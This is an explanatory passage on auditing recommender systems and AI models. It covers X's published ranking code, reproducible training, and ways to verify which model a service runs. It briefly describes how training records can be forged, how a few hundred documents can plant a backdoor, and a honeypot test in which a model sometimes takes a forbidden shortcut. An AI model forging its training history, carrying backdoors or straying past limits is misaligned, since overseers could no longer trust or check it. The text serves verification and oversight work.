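Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that even complicated software can be understood. Somebody decided that the system was good enough to use, and reviewers can ask why. They can ask who chose the requirements, which alternatives those people rejected, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Reviewers can also measure results from outside, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll considers it malpractice for a company to deploy a system if it can't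 explain why the system is fit for its purpose.

That is a good answer to a company hiding behind the complexity of its own product, but it may overstate what the company's records will reveal. In the mortgage case, the bank could produce a written requirement not to use race and evidence that the programmers followed it. Those documents would not show the pattern that led to the rejections, because they would record what people intended and nobody had intended that pattern. Comparing applicants' outcomes by race would expose it, if someone thought to do so.

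Kroll also says that open source brings understanding only if enough people examine the code, which bears on Raymond's argument.

### What X has published

The social network X has given people an unusual opportunity to read its source code. On 31 March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it published much of the code that chooses posts for each user's "For You" timeline. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the system would probably show people. The company has since made two more big releases.

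| Release | What X published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The code of the recommender, and a separate file with the weights in its ranking formula | The trained models, the training data and much of the code for detecting abuse |
| September 2025 | A large update to the same repository, which connects the recommender to X's language model, Grok | The trained models, Grok's prompts and the ranking weights in use |
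| January 2026 | A new repository for a rewritten recommender, with a ranking model based on Grok | The trained ranking model, the training data and the ranking weights |

The heart of the system is a sum. Trained models predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability *p* by a ranking weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

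X chooses these ranking weights, whereas training sets the much larger number of weights inside the models that make the predictions.

In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan called the ranking weights the most important thing in Twitter's 2023 release and noted that they were not in the code. Twitter changed them too often to keep them there, so it published them separately. He wrote that Twitter couldn't publish the models or the training data without violating users' privacy. This seriously limits reviewers, because the data matter more than the code. Models trained on the same data by different methods usually behave more alike than models trained by the same method on different data.

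Many people read the code in the first few days, and some drew wrong conclusions from genuine code because they had not checked what it was for. Social Media Today (2023) passed on a list in which a like boosted a post 30-fold, a retweet 20-fold and a reply not at all. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, warned that people claiming to have found ranking parameters were looking at a search tool, which only fetched posts for the ranking model to score later. The published ranking weights counted a reply for far more than a like. Messing also corrected reports that Twitter was pushing down posts about Ukraine, since that code belonged to Spaces, its audio chat service.

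### Is a reply worth 27 retweets or 27 likes?

Three years later, reports still differ on the most quoted number in the release. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) values a reply at 27 retweets. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), University of St. Gallen researchers who audited X's code, value it at 27 likes.

The revised version of the 2023 README that listed the ranking weights supports Bekavac and Mayer. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes.

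Engadget's figure probably comes from the first version of the same file. Within days of the release, Messing read that file as valuing a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets and a reply that the author responded to at 75, which fits a weight of 27 for a reply. According to Landian News, Twitter then replaced the weights because they were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive. ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023) dates the new weights to 5 April. If this is right, the published weight of a reply fell from 27 to 13.5 within a week, and the number 27 remained only by coincidence, because 13.5 is 27 times 0.5.

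Landian News also misread the file's lack of a weight for verified users as a sign that Twitter might soon recommend only their posts. The March code did favour verified users, but the multipliers were in a different file.

Outsiders can still learn something from the formula. Because the program adds up its predictions, a high predicted chance of a like can offset a low predicted chance of a reply. If the chance of a reply falls by one percentage point, the score falls by 0.135, and a rise of 27 percentage points in the chance of a like restores it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this helps posts from unreliable sources, which get more of their engagement from quick reactions. They rebuilt the 2023 system in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 American election. Changing the ranking weights barely reduced these posts' advantage and sometimes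 increased it. Holding posts back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations reduced it. Li and Gao didn't have full access to X's production logs, so their findings are about a reconstruction, but they could not have built it without the published formula.

### Auditing 615,000 lines of code

Careful audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, had inspected source code directly. Their own audit covers the September 2025 version of X's repository, which has about 615,000 lines.

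Reading that much code from beginning to end is impractical, so Bekavac and Mayer started with X's public statements to learn which parts were new or in use. They then went to the code that assembles the visible timeline and worked backwards, following each decision to the components and data behind it. At every step they checked reachability, meaning whether the part of the program that serves the timeline ever calls the code in question. They followed each trail until it ended in something they could read or something X had not released. Anthropic's Claude models helped them trace references between files, and the two researchers checked every claim about the code themselves.

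The review sorts the components into four classes by how much a reader can find out about them. It also lists 13 places where code in use depends on something missing from the release.

| Class | What a reader can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | 3 |
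| III. Interface only | That the program calls something, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts | 6 |
| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into timelines | 4 |

Bekavac and Mayer follow one post through X's system. The post is a reply by a user with a blue checkmark, and it is a candidate to be shown to someone who doesn't follow that user. A component that draws on about 35 sources fetches the post, and settings outside the code determine which sources it uses. Fixed rules then drop the post if it is over 48 hours old, if it is a duplicate, or if the viewer has already seen it. These rules are class I code, and anyone can confirm what they do.

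The released code shows less about the steps that follow. Outside services attach information such as the author's checkmark and, if X has enabled them, Grok's labels. A model called Navi, which is not in the release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The program multiplies the predictions by the ranking weights and adds the results. Because the post is a reply from outside the viewer's network, the program multiplies its score by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56.25% of it, unless X has changed those factors. The release sets all 30 ranking weights to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X presumably uses other values.

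The class III dead ends include Navi, a second ranking model, and the prompts and model behind Grok's labels. The code shows that Grok can mark a post as "spam" or "low quality" and that a filter may then remove a post marked as spam. It doesn't show what Grok counts as spam or how often its labels are wrong. A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer point to Meta's AI agent Muse, which receives the explanation "safety blocklist" when it can't open certain websites, including the New York Times and the BBC.

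#### From a written boost to a learned one

The blue checkmark shows what reviewers lose when a learned rule replaces a written one. Twitter once gave it to accounts it had confirmed as authentic and notable, but X sells it with a subscription. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who didn't. Anyone who could read the code could quote those numbers to a regulator. But the numbers were less informative than they looked because, as Narayanan explained, quadrupling a post's score doesn't quadruple its audience, which also depends on how users react and how the system responds to them.

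By September 2025 those multipliers were gone. The checkmark is now one of the inputs to the ranking model, so it may raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. The code doesn't show which, just as a reviewer who can see that the bank's formula uses a postcode can't tell what effect it has without knowing *w*₂. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X could show the checkmark's effect by running the model on matched posts, with the checkmark switched on and then off, and publishing the scores.

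The code reveals more about another sensitive input, a label that classifies posts as left, right or neutral when X switches on the Grok labels. A programmer noted beside it that it does not affect recommendations. According to the audit, no filter, multiplier or model input in the released code uses the label, which supports the note. However, the program can record how many posts of each kind it has shown to each identified user. That logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or who reads the logs.

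#### Code that no longer runs

The 2025 update rebuilt the "For You" timeline but left three older sections of the program in the repository, where nothing calls them. They contain 36 references to settings that the current release doesn't define, including the 17 ranking weights of the 2023 system, a rule favouring verified authors, and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the reachability check, Bekavac and Mayer would have counted all 36 as missing parts of the live system, and a less careful reader might have accused X of things that the current code no longer does.

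The check works only on the code that X released, and Bekavac and Mayer can't tell whether X runs that code. Musk said in 2023 that the recommender would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository, *the algorithm*, has had two substantial updates since then. Outsiders also can't build the program and compare it with the one X runs. According to the README, most components come with build files, but there is no top-level file for building the whole program.

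Bekavac and Mayer list what X would have to add:

- the values in use for the ranking weights and switches, which would move those parts from class II to class I
- Grok's prompts and training objectives, and its accuracy for each label
- a list of the parts of the code that actually run
- new versions of the code whenever the live system changes.

Researchers may be able to request some of this under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

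Bekavac and Mayer argue that even Grok's prompts and weights would not be enough, because the model might label the same post differently on a second run. Kroll would probably object that computers are deterministic machines and that a system whose results nobody can reproduce is badly engineered. A simpler solution is for X to give auditors the labels it used, since its recommender labels each post once and stores the result.

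### The 2026 recommender

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the repository that X published in January 2026. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, a Grok-based model called Phoenix now ranks posts. The 2023 system also ranked posts by a neural network's predictions, although a researcher quoted by Engadget contrasts Phoenix with an older system that added up real likes and shares. The difference is in the model's inputs. Engineers used to design hundreds of them by hand, such as whether a post contained an image or how many followers its author had. X says that it has removed all of these and that Phoenix works from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. A reviewer in 2023 could at least read the list of inputs and ask about the suspicious ones.

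X withheld the new ranking weights in January "for security reasons". Li and Gao report that X published them in August 2026, with the weight of a reply down from 13.5 to 5. If a like is still worth 0.5, a reply has fallen from 27 likes to 10. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the new system uses about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. To calculate a post's score, an outsider needs these predictions as well as the weights, and they come from the trained model that X left out of its January release.

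## Confirming how a model was trained and which model is running

Suppose X had also released its trained ranking model, training data and training code. An outsider who reran the training would almost certainly have got different weights from the released ones, even if X had been honest and the outsider had followed its recipe exactly.

The reason is the way computers add. They store most of the numbers in a network as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8, so the order of a sum can change the answer:

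(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the bracket should give −99,999,999. The computer has to round this to −100,000,000, and the 1 disappears.

Rounding differences in training are usually much smaller than this, but there are many of them. Every training step adds up long lists of numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each list among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on the chip, which affects the rounding. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences build up over tens of thousands of steps.

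Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation give the same result every time on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same result on different hardware, down to the last bit. A developer might train a model ten times on one GPU and get identical weights each time, while a reviewer with another kind of GPU gets different weights. The reviewer then can't tell whether the difference comes from rounding or from something the developer concealed.

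### Accepting weights that are close enough

One response is to allow for some rounding error. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer gives the reviewer a series of checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The reviewer loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and rejects the record if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint. Checking every pair of checkpoints would mean repeating the whole training, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so the reviewer checks only some.

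Researchers soon found ways to forge these records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two. A developer can produce a plausible history of training that never happened by choosing supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones, or by constructing or reordering the data so that each step moves the weights in the direction the developer wants.

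Choi and colleagues' own scheme, proof-of-training-data, blocks both tricks by calculating the random seed from the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one document scrambles both. The scheme also has a cheap test for every stretch of training, based on how well a model remembers what it has just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the test compares two losses:

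memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

If the training record is genuine, the model's memorisation of a text peaks at the first checkpoint after it trained on that text. If the developer invented the checkpoints, or mixed them from two other sets of weights, the peak is missing. Testing 1% of the data this way, along with the checks on the seed, takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

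The memorisation test can't reveal data that the developer left out of the record, because the reviewer doesn't know which texts to try. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, Choi and colleagues added undisclosed computer code to the data for one stretch of training, equal to 5% of that stretch's data. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far between the two checkpoints, and repeating that stretch confirmed that the record was false.

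Smaller additions would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. This gap is serious because Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a few hundred documents, a tiny fraction of a language model's training data, can be enough to plant a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues cite this result as a reason to give up tolerances and make training exactly repeatable.

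### How an auditor replays a step of Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, a company that develops tools for verifying machine learning. In September 2026 it released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with everything needed to repeat any step of its training. The method has four parts:

1. **Fix the arithmetic.** Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every kind of processor. It also removes subtler differences. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do the same.
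2. **Fix the data.** The seed, which was 42, and the dataset determine a single sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long. Using more GPUs changes which one loads a given window but not the order of the windows.
3. **Record every step.** After each step, the training software calculated hashes of the data, the weights and the other numbers it needed to continue. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. Gensyn also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.
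4. **Replay.** The auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, combines their results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights, and compares the hash with the published one.

Even an average of 48 numbers can differ in its last bit between processors, because an ordinary processor divides by 48, while an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/48, so Gensyn made both multiply.

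Training took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each, and covered 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Engineering problems interrupted it several times. After each restart, the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones to confirm that the run had resumed correctly. This was useful practice for an audit, but the company was checking its own work on its own cluster.

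### How much of the run do auditors need to check?

Repeating the whole training run is impractical for anyone with one computer. At the speed Gensyn measured on an eight-GPU machine, one of those GPUs would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many independent auditors to replay a few steps each, just as different users of open-source software may check different modules.

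Suppose auditors replay 10% of the training steps, chosen at random. If the developer secretly changed one step, the auditors have a 10% chance of catching it. Replaying later steps doesn't reveal the change, because those steps start from the altered weights and replay perfectly. If the developer changed ten steps, the chance that the auditors miss all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so they catch at least one about 65% of the time.

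These odds are good if the developer cheats throughout the run, but poor if it alters only one step. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, auditors have to replay 95% of the run. A step in the main part of the training contains about 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 3,500 documents of average length, so the few hundred documents in Souly and colleagues' finding would easily fit in one. The documents might be less effective if the model saw them all at once, but an auditor can't assume that they would be.

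They also have to coordinate, because if 80,957 people each replayed one step at random, many would choose the same ones and they would cover only about 63% of the run. Replaying a step requires the weights from just before it. With a checkpoint only every 100 steps, it makes more sense to replay all 100 steps between two checkpoints, which would take one GPU about a day. But then ten altered steps between the same two checkpoints are no easier to catch than one.

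Someone also has to confirm that the auditors exist and did the work. Publishing OpenSSL's code didn't ensure that enough people read it, and replaying a step of training is slower and duller than reading code.

### What exact replay costs

On the full cluster, ordinary optimised software processed about 1,136,000 tokens a second and Gensyn's reproducible version processed about 217,500. Gensyn therefore describes reproducible training as roughly five times slower than optimised training. This comparison leaves out the time spent calculating hashes, which an audit requires. With hashing on, the reproducible version processed 169,400 tokens a second, which makes it closer to seven times slower.

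Because of the extra cost, Gensyn could afford only a tenth of the training data that Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B at the same stage of training. Gensyn also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, but the resulting model predicted text somewhat worse than a version it trained in the usual format. K2-Horizon's largest model has more than 200 times as many parameters as Open-1B and trained on about 40 times as many tokens. A fivefold surcharge would be very hard to justify at that scale.

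Gensyn has an interest in showing that its approach works, and it calls RepOps "proprietary". Auditors who depend on RepOps are checking Gensyn's claim with its own tool. A second library that was written by someone else and produced the same hashes would be stronger evidence. Wheeler's test for infected compilers uses an unrelated compiler for much the same reason.

### A true history can still produce a bad model

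Even if auditors replayed all 80,957 steps and every hash matched, they would have verified only how the model got its weights. In the mortgage case, a perfect replay of the bank's training would reproduce the penalty on Ann's address, because the penalty came from the loan records.

Replay lets an auditor be certain which documents the model saw. Donaghy and colleagues overstate this when they say an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", because Open-1B saw about 295 million documents, and reading one a minute nonstop would take about 560 years. Most are web pages, so an outsider could have written a harmful one years before Gensyn collected them. Replay would then confirm that the model had trained on it. The method can expose a backdoor that the developer planted with undisclosed data, but if the harmful documents are in the published dataset, someone has to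 find them there or search the trained weights for their effects.

Training a model only on harmless documents doesn't guarantee that it will be harmless either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a developer's filters. The paper cites evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from information scattered through their training data.

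Open-1B also stops at pre-training, whereas chatbots go through further stages. In some of these stages, as with K2-Horizon, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the training data don't exist beforehand. Choi and colleagues' scheme doesn't work for this kind of training because it has to calculate the seed from the data in advance. An exact replay would have to reproduce the model's attempts as well as the updates to its weights.

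### Comparing a service's answers with the model

Suppose reviewers have thoroughly examined a model and published their findings, and a customer sends a prompt to a service that claims to run it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what the customer can't tell from the reply, including which model wrote it, whether the provider rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised, and whether the provider cut the answer short. A provider has a motive to substitute a smaller model, because it is cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters replacing one with 70 billion, and notes that a provider may also substitute a model by accident.

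An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can test whether the answers look like its work. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, send a service 200 ordinary prompts, then run the claimed model over each answer to see how probable it finds every token. A token with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log *p*, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Each answer gets a score:

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

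The expected surprisal is the average surprisal the claimed model's own choices would have at the same points in the text. A score above 3 means the claimed model would rarely write such an answer.

Honest providers can also produce unusual scores because they choose different settings, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Mei and colleagues find the temperature at which the whole batch's scores centre on zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, they raise the alarm if there are more than 7 in 200.

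They tried this on 26 services that they judged honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They also simulated providers that sent one request in ten to another model. In 13 of 16 cases, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In one case, with long answers from Qwen3.6-27B as its developer serves it, the test almost never detected the substitution, even when that model answered a quarter of the requests.

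Services that stored the weights in a very coarse 4-bit format nearly always passed audits that used short answers, even though reviewers may have examined a more precise version. One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a failure can mean that the provider changed the instructions rather than the model.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that output-only checks are often unreliable against realistic ways of substituting one model for another. Claude's customers can't use Mei and colleagues' test because they don't have the weights, but an appointed reviewer with the weights could run it on the public service.

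### Recomputing a sample of answers

If the provider cooperates, the auditor can check individual answers instead of looking for a statistical pattern. The provider keeps a record of each request, and the auditor picks some at random and runs the model on them again. If the provider uses another model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model. The provider has to commit to its records before it learns which requests the auditor will pick, because otherwise it could run the right model on only those requests.

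Rounding is a problem here too. The result can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at the same moment, because this changes the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how they are rounded. The effect is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which token the model produces, and every later token then depends on the changed one. TOPLOC, a scheme from 2025, avoids this problem by comparing the network's internal values, which should be close even if they aren't identical. According to Solberg, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of these values with each answer, and an auditor who has the model can check it approximately.

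The alternative is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. Integers give the same total in whatever order a computer adds them, as long as the total fits in the available space. Solberg, who works for MoonMath.ai, converts a language model into one that uses only integers, with a definite rule for every rounding. The model can still choose its tokens at random, but it draws the random numbers from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the customer, so the provider can't keep trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Anyone who has the weights can then reproduce an answer exactly, and a referee can settle a dispute about what the model should have answered by running the disputed part of the calculation.

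But the integer version differs somewhat from the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two newer models, the integer versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the differences may seldom matter. Still, reviewers who have examined only the original should repeat their tests on the version that customers will use.

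### Attestation by the hardware

Hardware attestation is another way to check what a chip is running. A processor with a protected area calculates a hash of the program and weights loaded into it, then signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one the reviewers published. Neither the customer nor the manufacturer has to see the weights.

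This approach avoids the huge calculations that cryptographic proofs require, because the model runs more or less normally. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. The provider usually keeps the machine in its own building, which gives it plenty of time and opportunity to attack the hardware.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, as the government does in the visa lottery example. With each answer, it then proves that the committed weights produced that answer from the given prompt, without revealing the weights.

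Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. The provider has to express the whole calculation as equations between polynomials, and the checker tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so one wrong multiplication anywhere in the model makes the equations fail almost everywhere. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false proof in Solberg's system, Sable, has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing. By comparison, auditors who replay a tenth of a training run will probably miss a single altered step.

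Producing the proof takes a lot of computing time. In 2024, researchers could prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with much smaller models, the size of GPT-2 (*zkGPT*). *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large reading only 16 tokens took 526 seconds on ordinary processors. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called such proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

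That judgement was soon out of date. Sable can prove Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs about 6 cents at public prices. Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for any one token.

Each system falls short of a full guarantee. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. The proof for 4,096 tokens is also about 135 megabytes. For these reasons, he intends the system for open-weight models and for auditors with good equipment. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. But Solberg, whose system competes with it, notes that by default each proof checks only one token. An optional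 setting checks every token in a reply, but to a looser standard, and neither setting checks the random choices between likely tokens.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed by checking less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the internal values of a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system takes 388 seconds. The customer checks only the values on the path, so a small change elsewhere could go undetected.

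A proof can also tie a test result to a particular model. Proving a whole training run is impractical, since one system needs about 15 minutes for each training step even on a small image-recognition network. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a test score instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves what the committed model scored on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't train the model to pass that test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Despite the "proof of training" in its title, the method gives no evidence of which data the developer used, but it lets a developer publish a test result that others can check while keeping the model secret.

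For all these proofs, the commitment must be computed from the weights that the reviewers examined. Otherwise, a provider could commit to a different model from the start and still produce valid proofs about that model.

| Method | What the checker needs | What a pass shows | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs (Mei and colleagues) | The answers and the weights | The answers resemble the claimed model's | Under $0.16 in fees and 2 to 8 minutes on one GPU per audit | 31 billion parameters |
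| Recomputing answers | The provider's records and the weights | The sampled answers came from the claimed model | One more run of the model for each answer checked | Any model that the checker can run |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's signature and the reviewers' hash | A genuine chip loaded the reviewed program and weights | Protected hardware for the service | Any model that fits in the protected hardware |
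| Cryptographic proof | The prompt, the answer, the proof and the commitment | The committed weights produced this answer | 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer, in Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B | 400.7 billion parameters (FlashProve) |

### The parts of the service around the model

A proof that a model gave a certain answer to a certain input is useful only if the customer knows what the input was. The provider's system prompt is part of that input, and it can change the answer as much as a different model would. A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret must also commit to it, so that reviewers who have read the prompt can confirm that it is still in use. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to build proofs that cover hidden prompts and hidden reasoning without revealing them, and that work with the ordinary floating-point models providers already run. Song's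 main test so far used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the method for keeping secrets is unfinished.

Filters and fallback models cause similar problems. If a filter passes a biology question from Claude Fable 5.2 to Opus 5, even a correct proof about Fable's weights is irrelevant to the answer. The customer would need evidence showing which model answered and that the filter followed its published rule. When a model uses web search, a proof could show that it read a particular page, but not that the website served that page.

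Attestation may handle the filters and the system prompt best, because the chip can include them in its hash along with the weights. Reviewers would then have to examine them as well as the model. Providers change system prompts and filters much more often than they train models, and changing even one word changes the hash. After each change, someone has to decide whether the reviewers' findings still apply.

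## Predicting behaviour from tests

Ten applicants were enough to show that the bank's model discriminated. If it had treated all ten fairly, the court would have learned much less, because a model that mishandles one application in five still passes all ten independent tests about 11% of the time.

Testers mostly care about cases they haven't tested. To predict how a system will behave in those cases, they have to assume that the test cases resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way during testing as it does afterwards. Even when both assumptions hold, the number of tests limits what testers can rule out.

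### What a thousand clean tests rule out

Suppose a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*. It gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper bound *p* on its failure rate satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Statisticians call this a 95% bound because a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

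Over 10 million uses, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures. The real number could be zero, but the tests don't exclude 30,000.

Making the bound on a failure rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials, which soon becomes impractical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 10,000 aircraft flying day and night for 34 years without a catastrophe. Aviation rules also make developers trace every line of code to a requirement, which provides evidence that flight tests can't.

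The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, they have 1,000 results. But if the system always does the same thing in a given scenario, those results are worth no more than 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%.

Testers can learn more from fewer trials by using a honeypot test, in which they deliberately leave a forbidden shortcut within the model's reach. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in one such test, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. A model that strays 0.07% of the time would have about a 50% chance of completing 1,000 trials without straying, so a smaller test could easily have missed the problem. But the rate applies only to situations like the honeypot, so multiplying it by the number of ordinary jobs would not predict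 how often the model will stray in a year.

The 3/*n* rule also treats all failures alike. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database) are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. If 1,000 trials produce 40 trivial mistakes and no catastrophes, the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes is still 0.3%.

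### Whether the tests resemble real use

Suppose a system fails on one in ten requests in Welsh and never fails otherwise. Its testers work in English and record 1,000 successes. If 5% of real requests are in Welsh, the system will fail on 0.5% of requests, well above the upper bound the testers calculated from their results, even though their arithmetic was correct.

Differences much smaller than a change of language can also affect an agent's behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same instructions in different words, much as one customer may write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Many agents were sensitive to the rewording, yet most coped well when the researchers made the agents' tools fail at random, which seems much harder to handle.

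The tests may also be wrong. Of 50 airline customer-service tasks in a set from the benchmark τ-bench, 24 had errors, such as incorrect answers in the marking key. An agent that confidently gave the right answer to one of these would have looked overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, the agents' measured predictability improved more than any other aspect of their reliability.

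Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Such a test should resemble the work that OpenAI's own staff give the model, but it may have little in common with what a hospital or a school will ask the model to do.

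### Average scores and single answers

If a bank knows that its model is right about 90% of applicants, it can estimate how many mistakes the model will make in a year, but it can't tell whether the model is right about any particular applicant.

Models with the same average score can differ greatly in how predictable their errors are. Suppose a bank tests two models. One gets every self-employed applicant wrong, and they make up a tenth of the total, while the other gets a random tenth wrong. The bank can send applications from the self-employed to a member of staff and rely on the first model for the rest, but staff would have to check every application if it used the second.

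Repeating each question helps to show whether a model's errors are spread across all the questions or confined to some of them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a benchmark based on real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, about 91% of its individual answers were right, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. If it instead got the same 62.5% of questions right every time and the others always wrong, its average was only 62.5%, but anyone who knew which questions it could answer could trust it completely on those.

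Researchers working on "predictable AI" try to identify in advance which questions a model will get wrong. *PredictaBoard* (2025) pairs a language model with an assessor, a program that estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly before the model sees it. It provides question-by-question results for leading models of the time and tests the assessor's forecasts on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. Its leaderboard is meant to rank pairs of models and assessors, so a slightly weaker model could rank higher if its failures were easier to predict.

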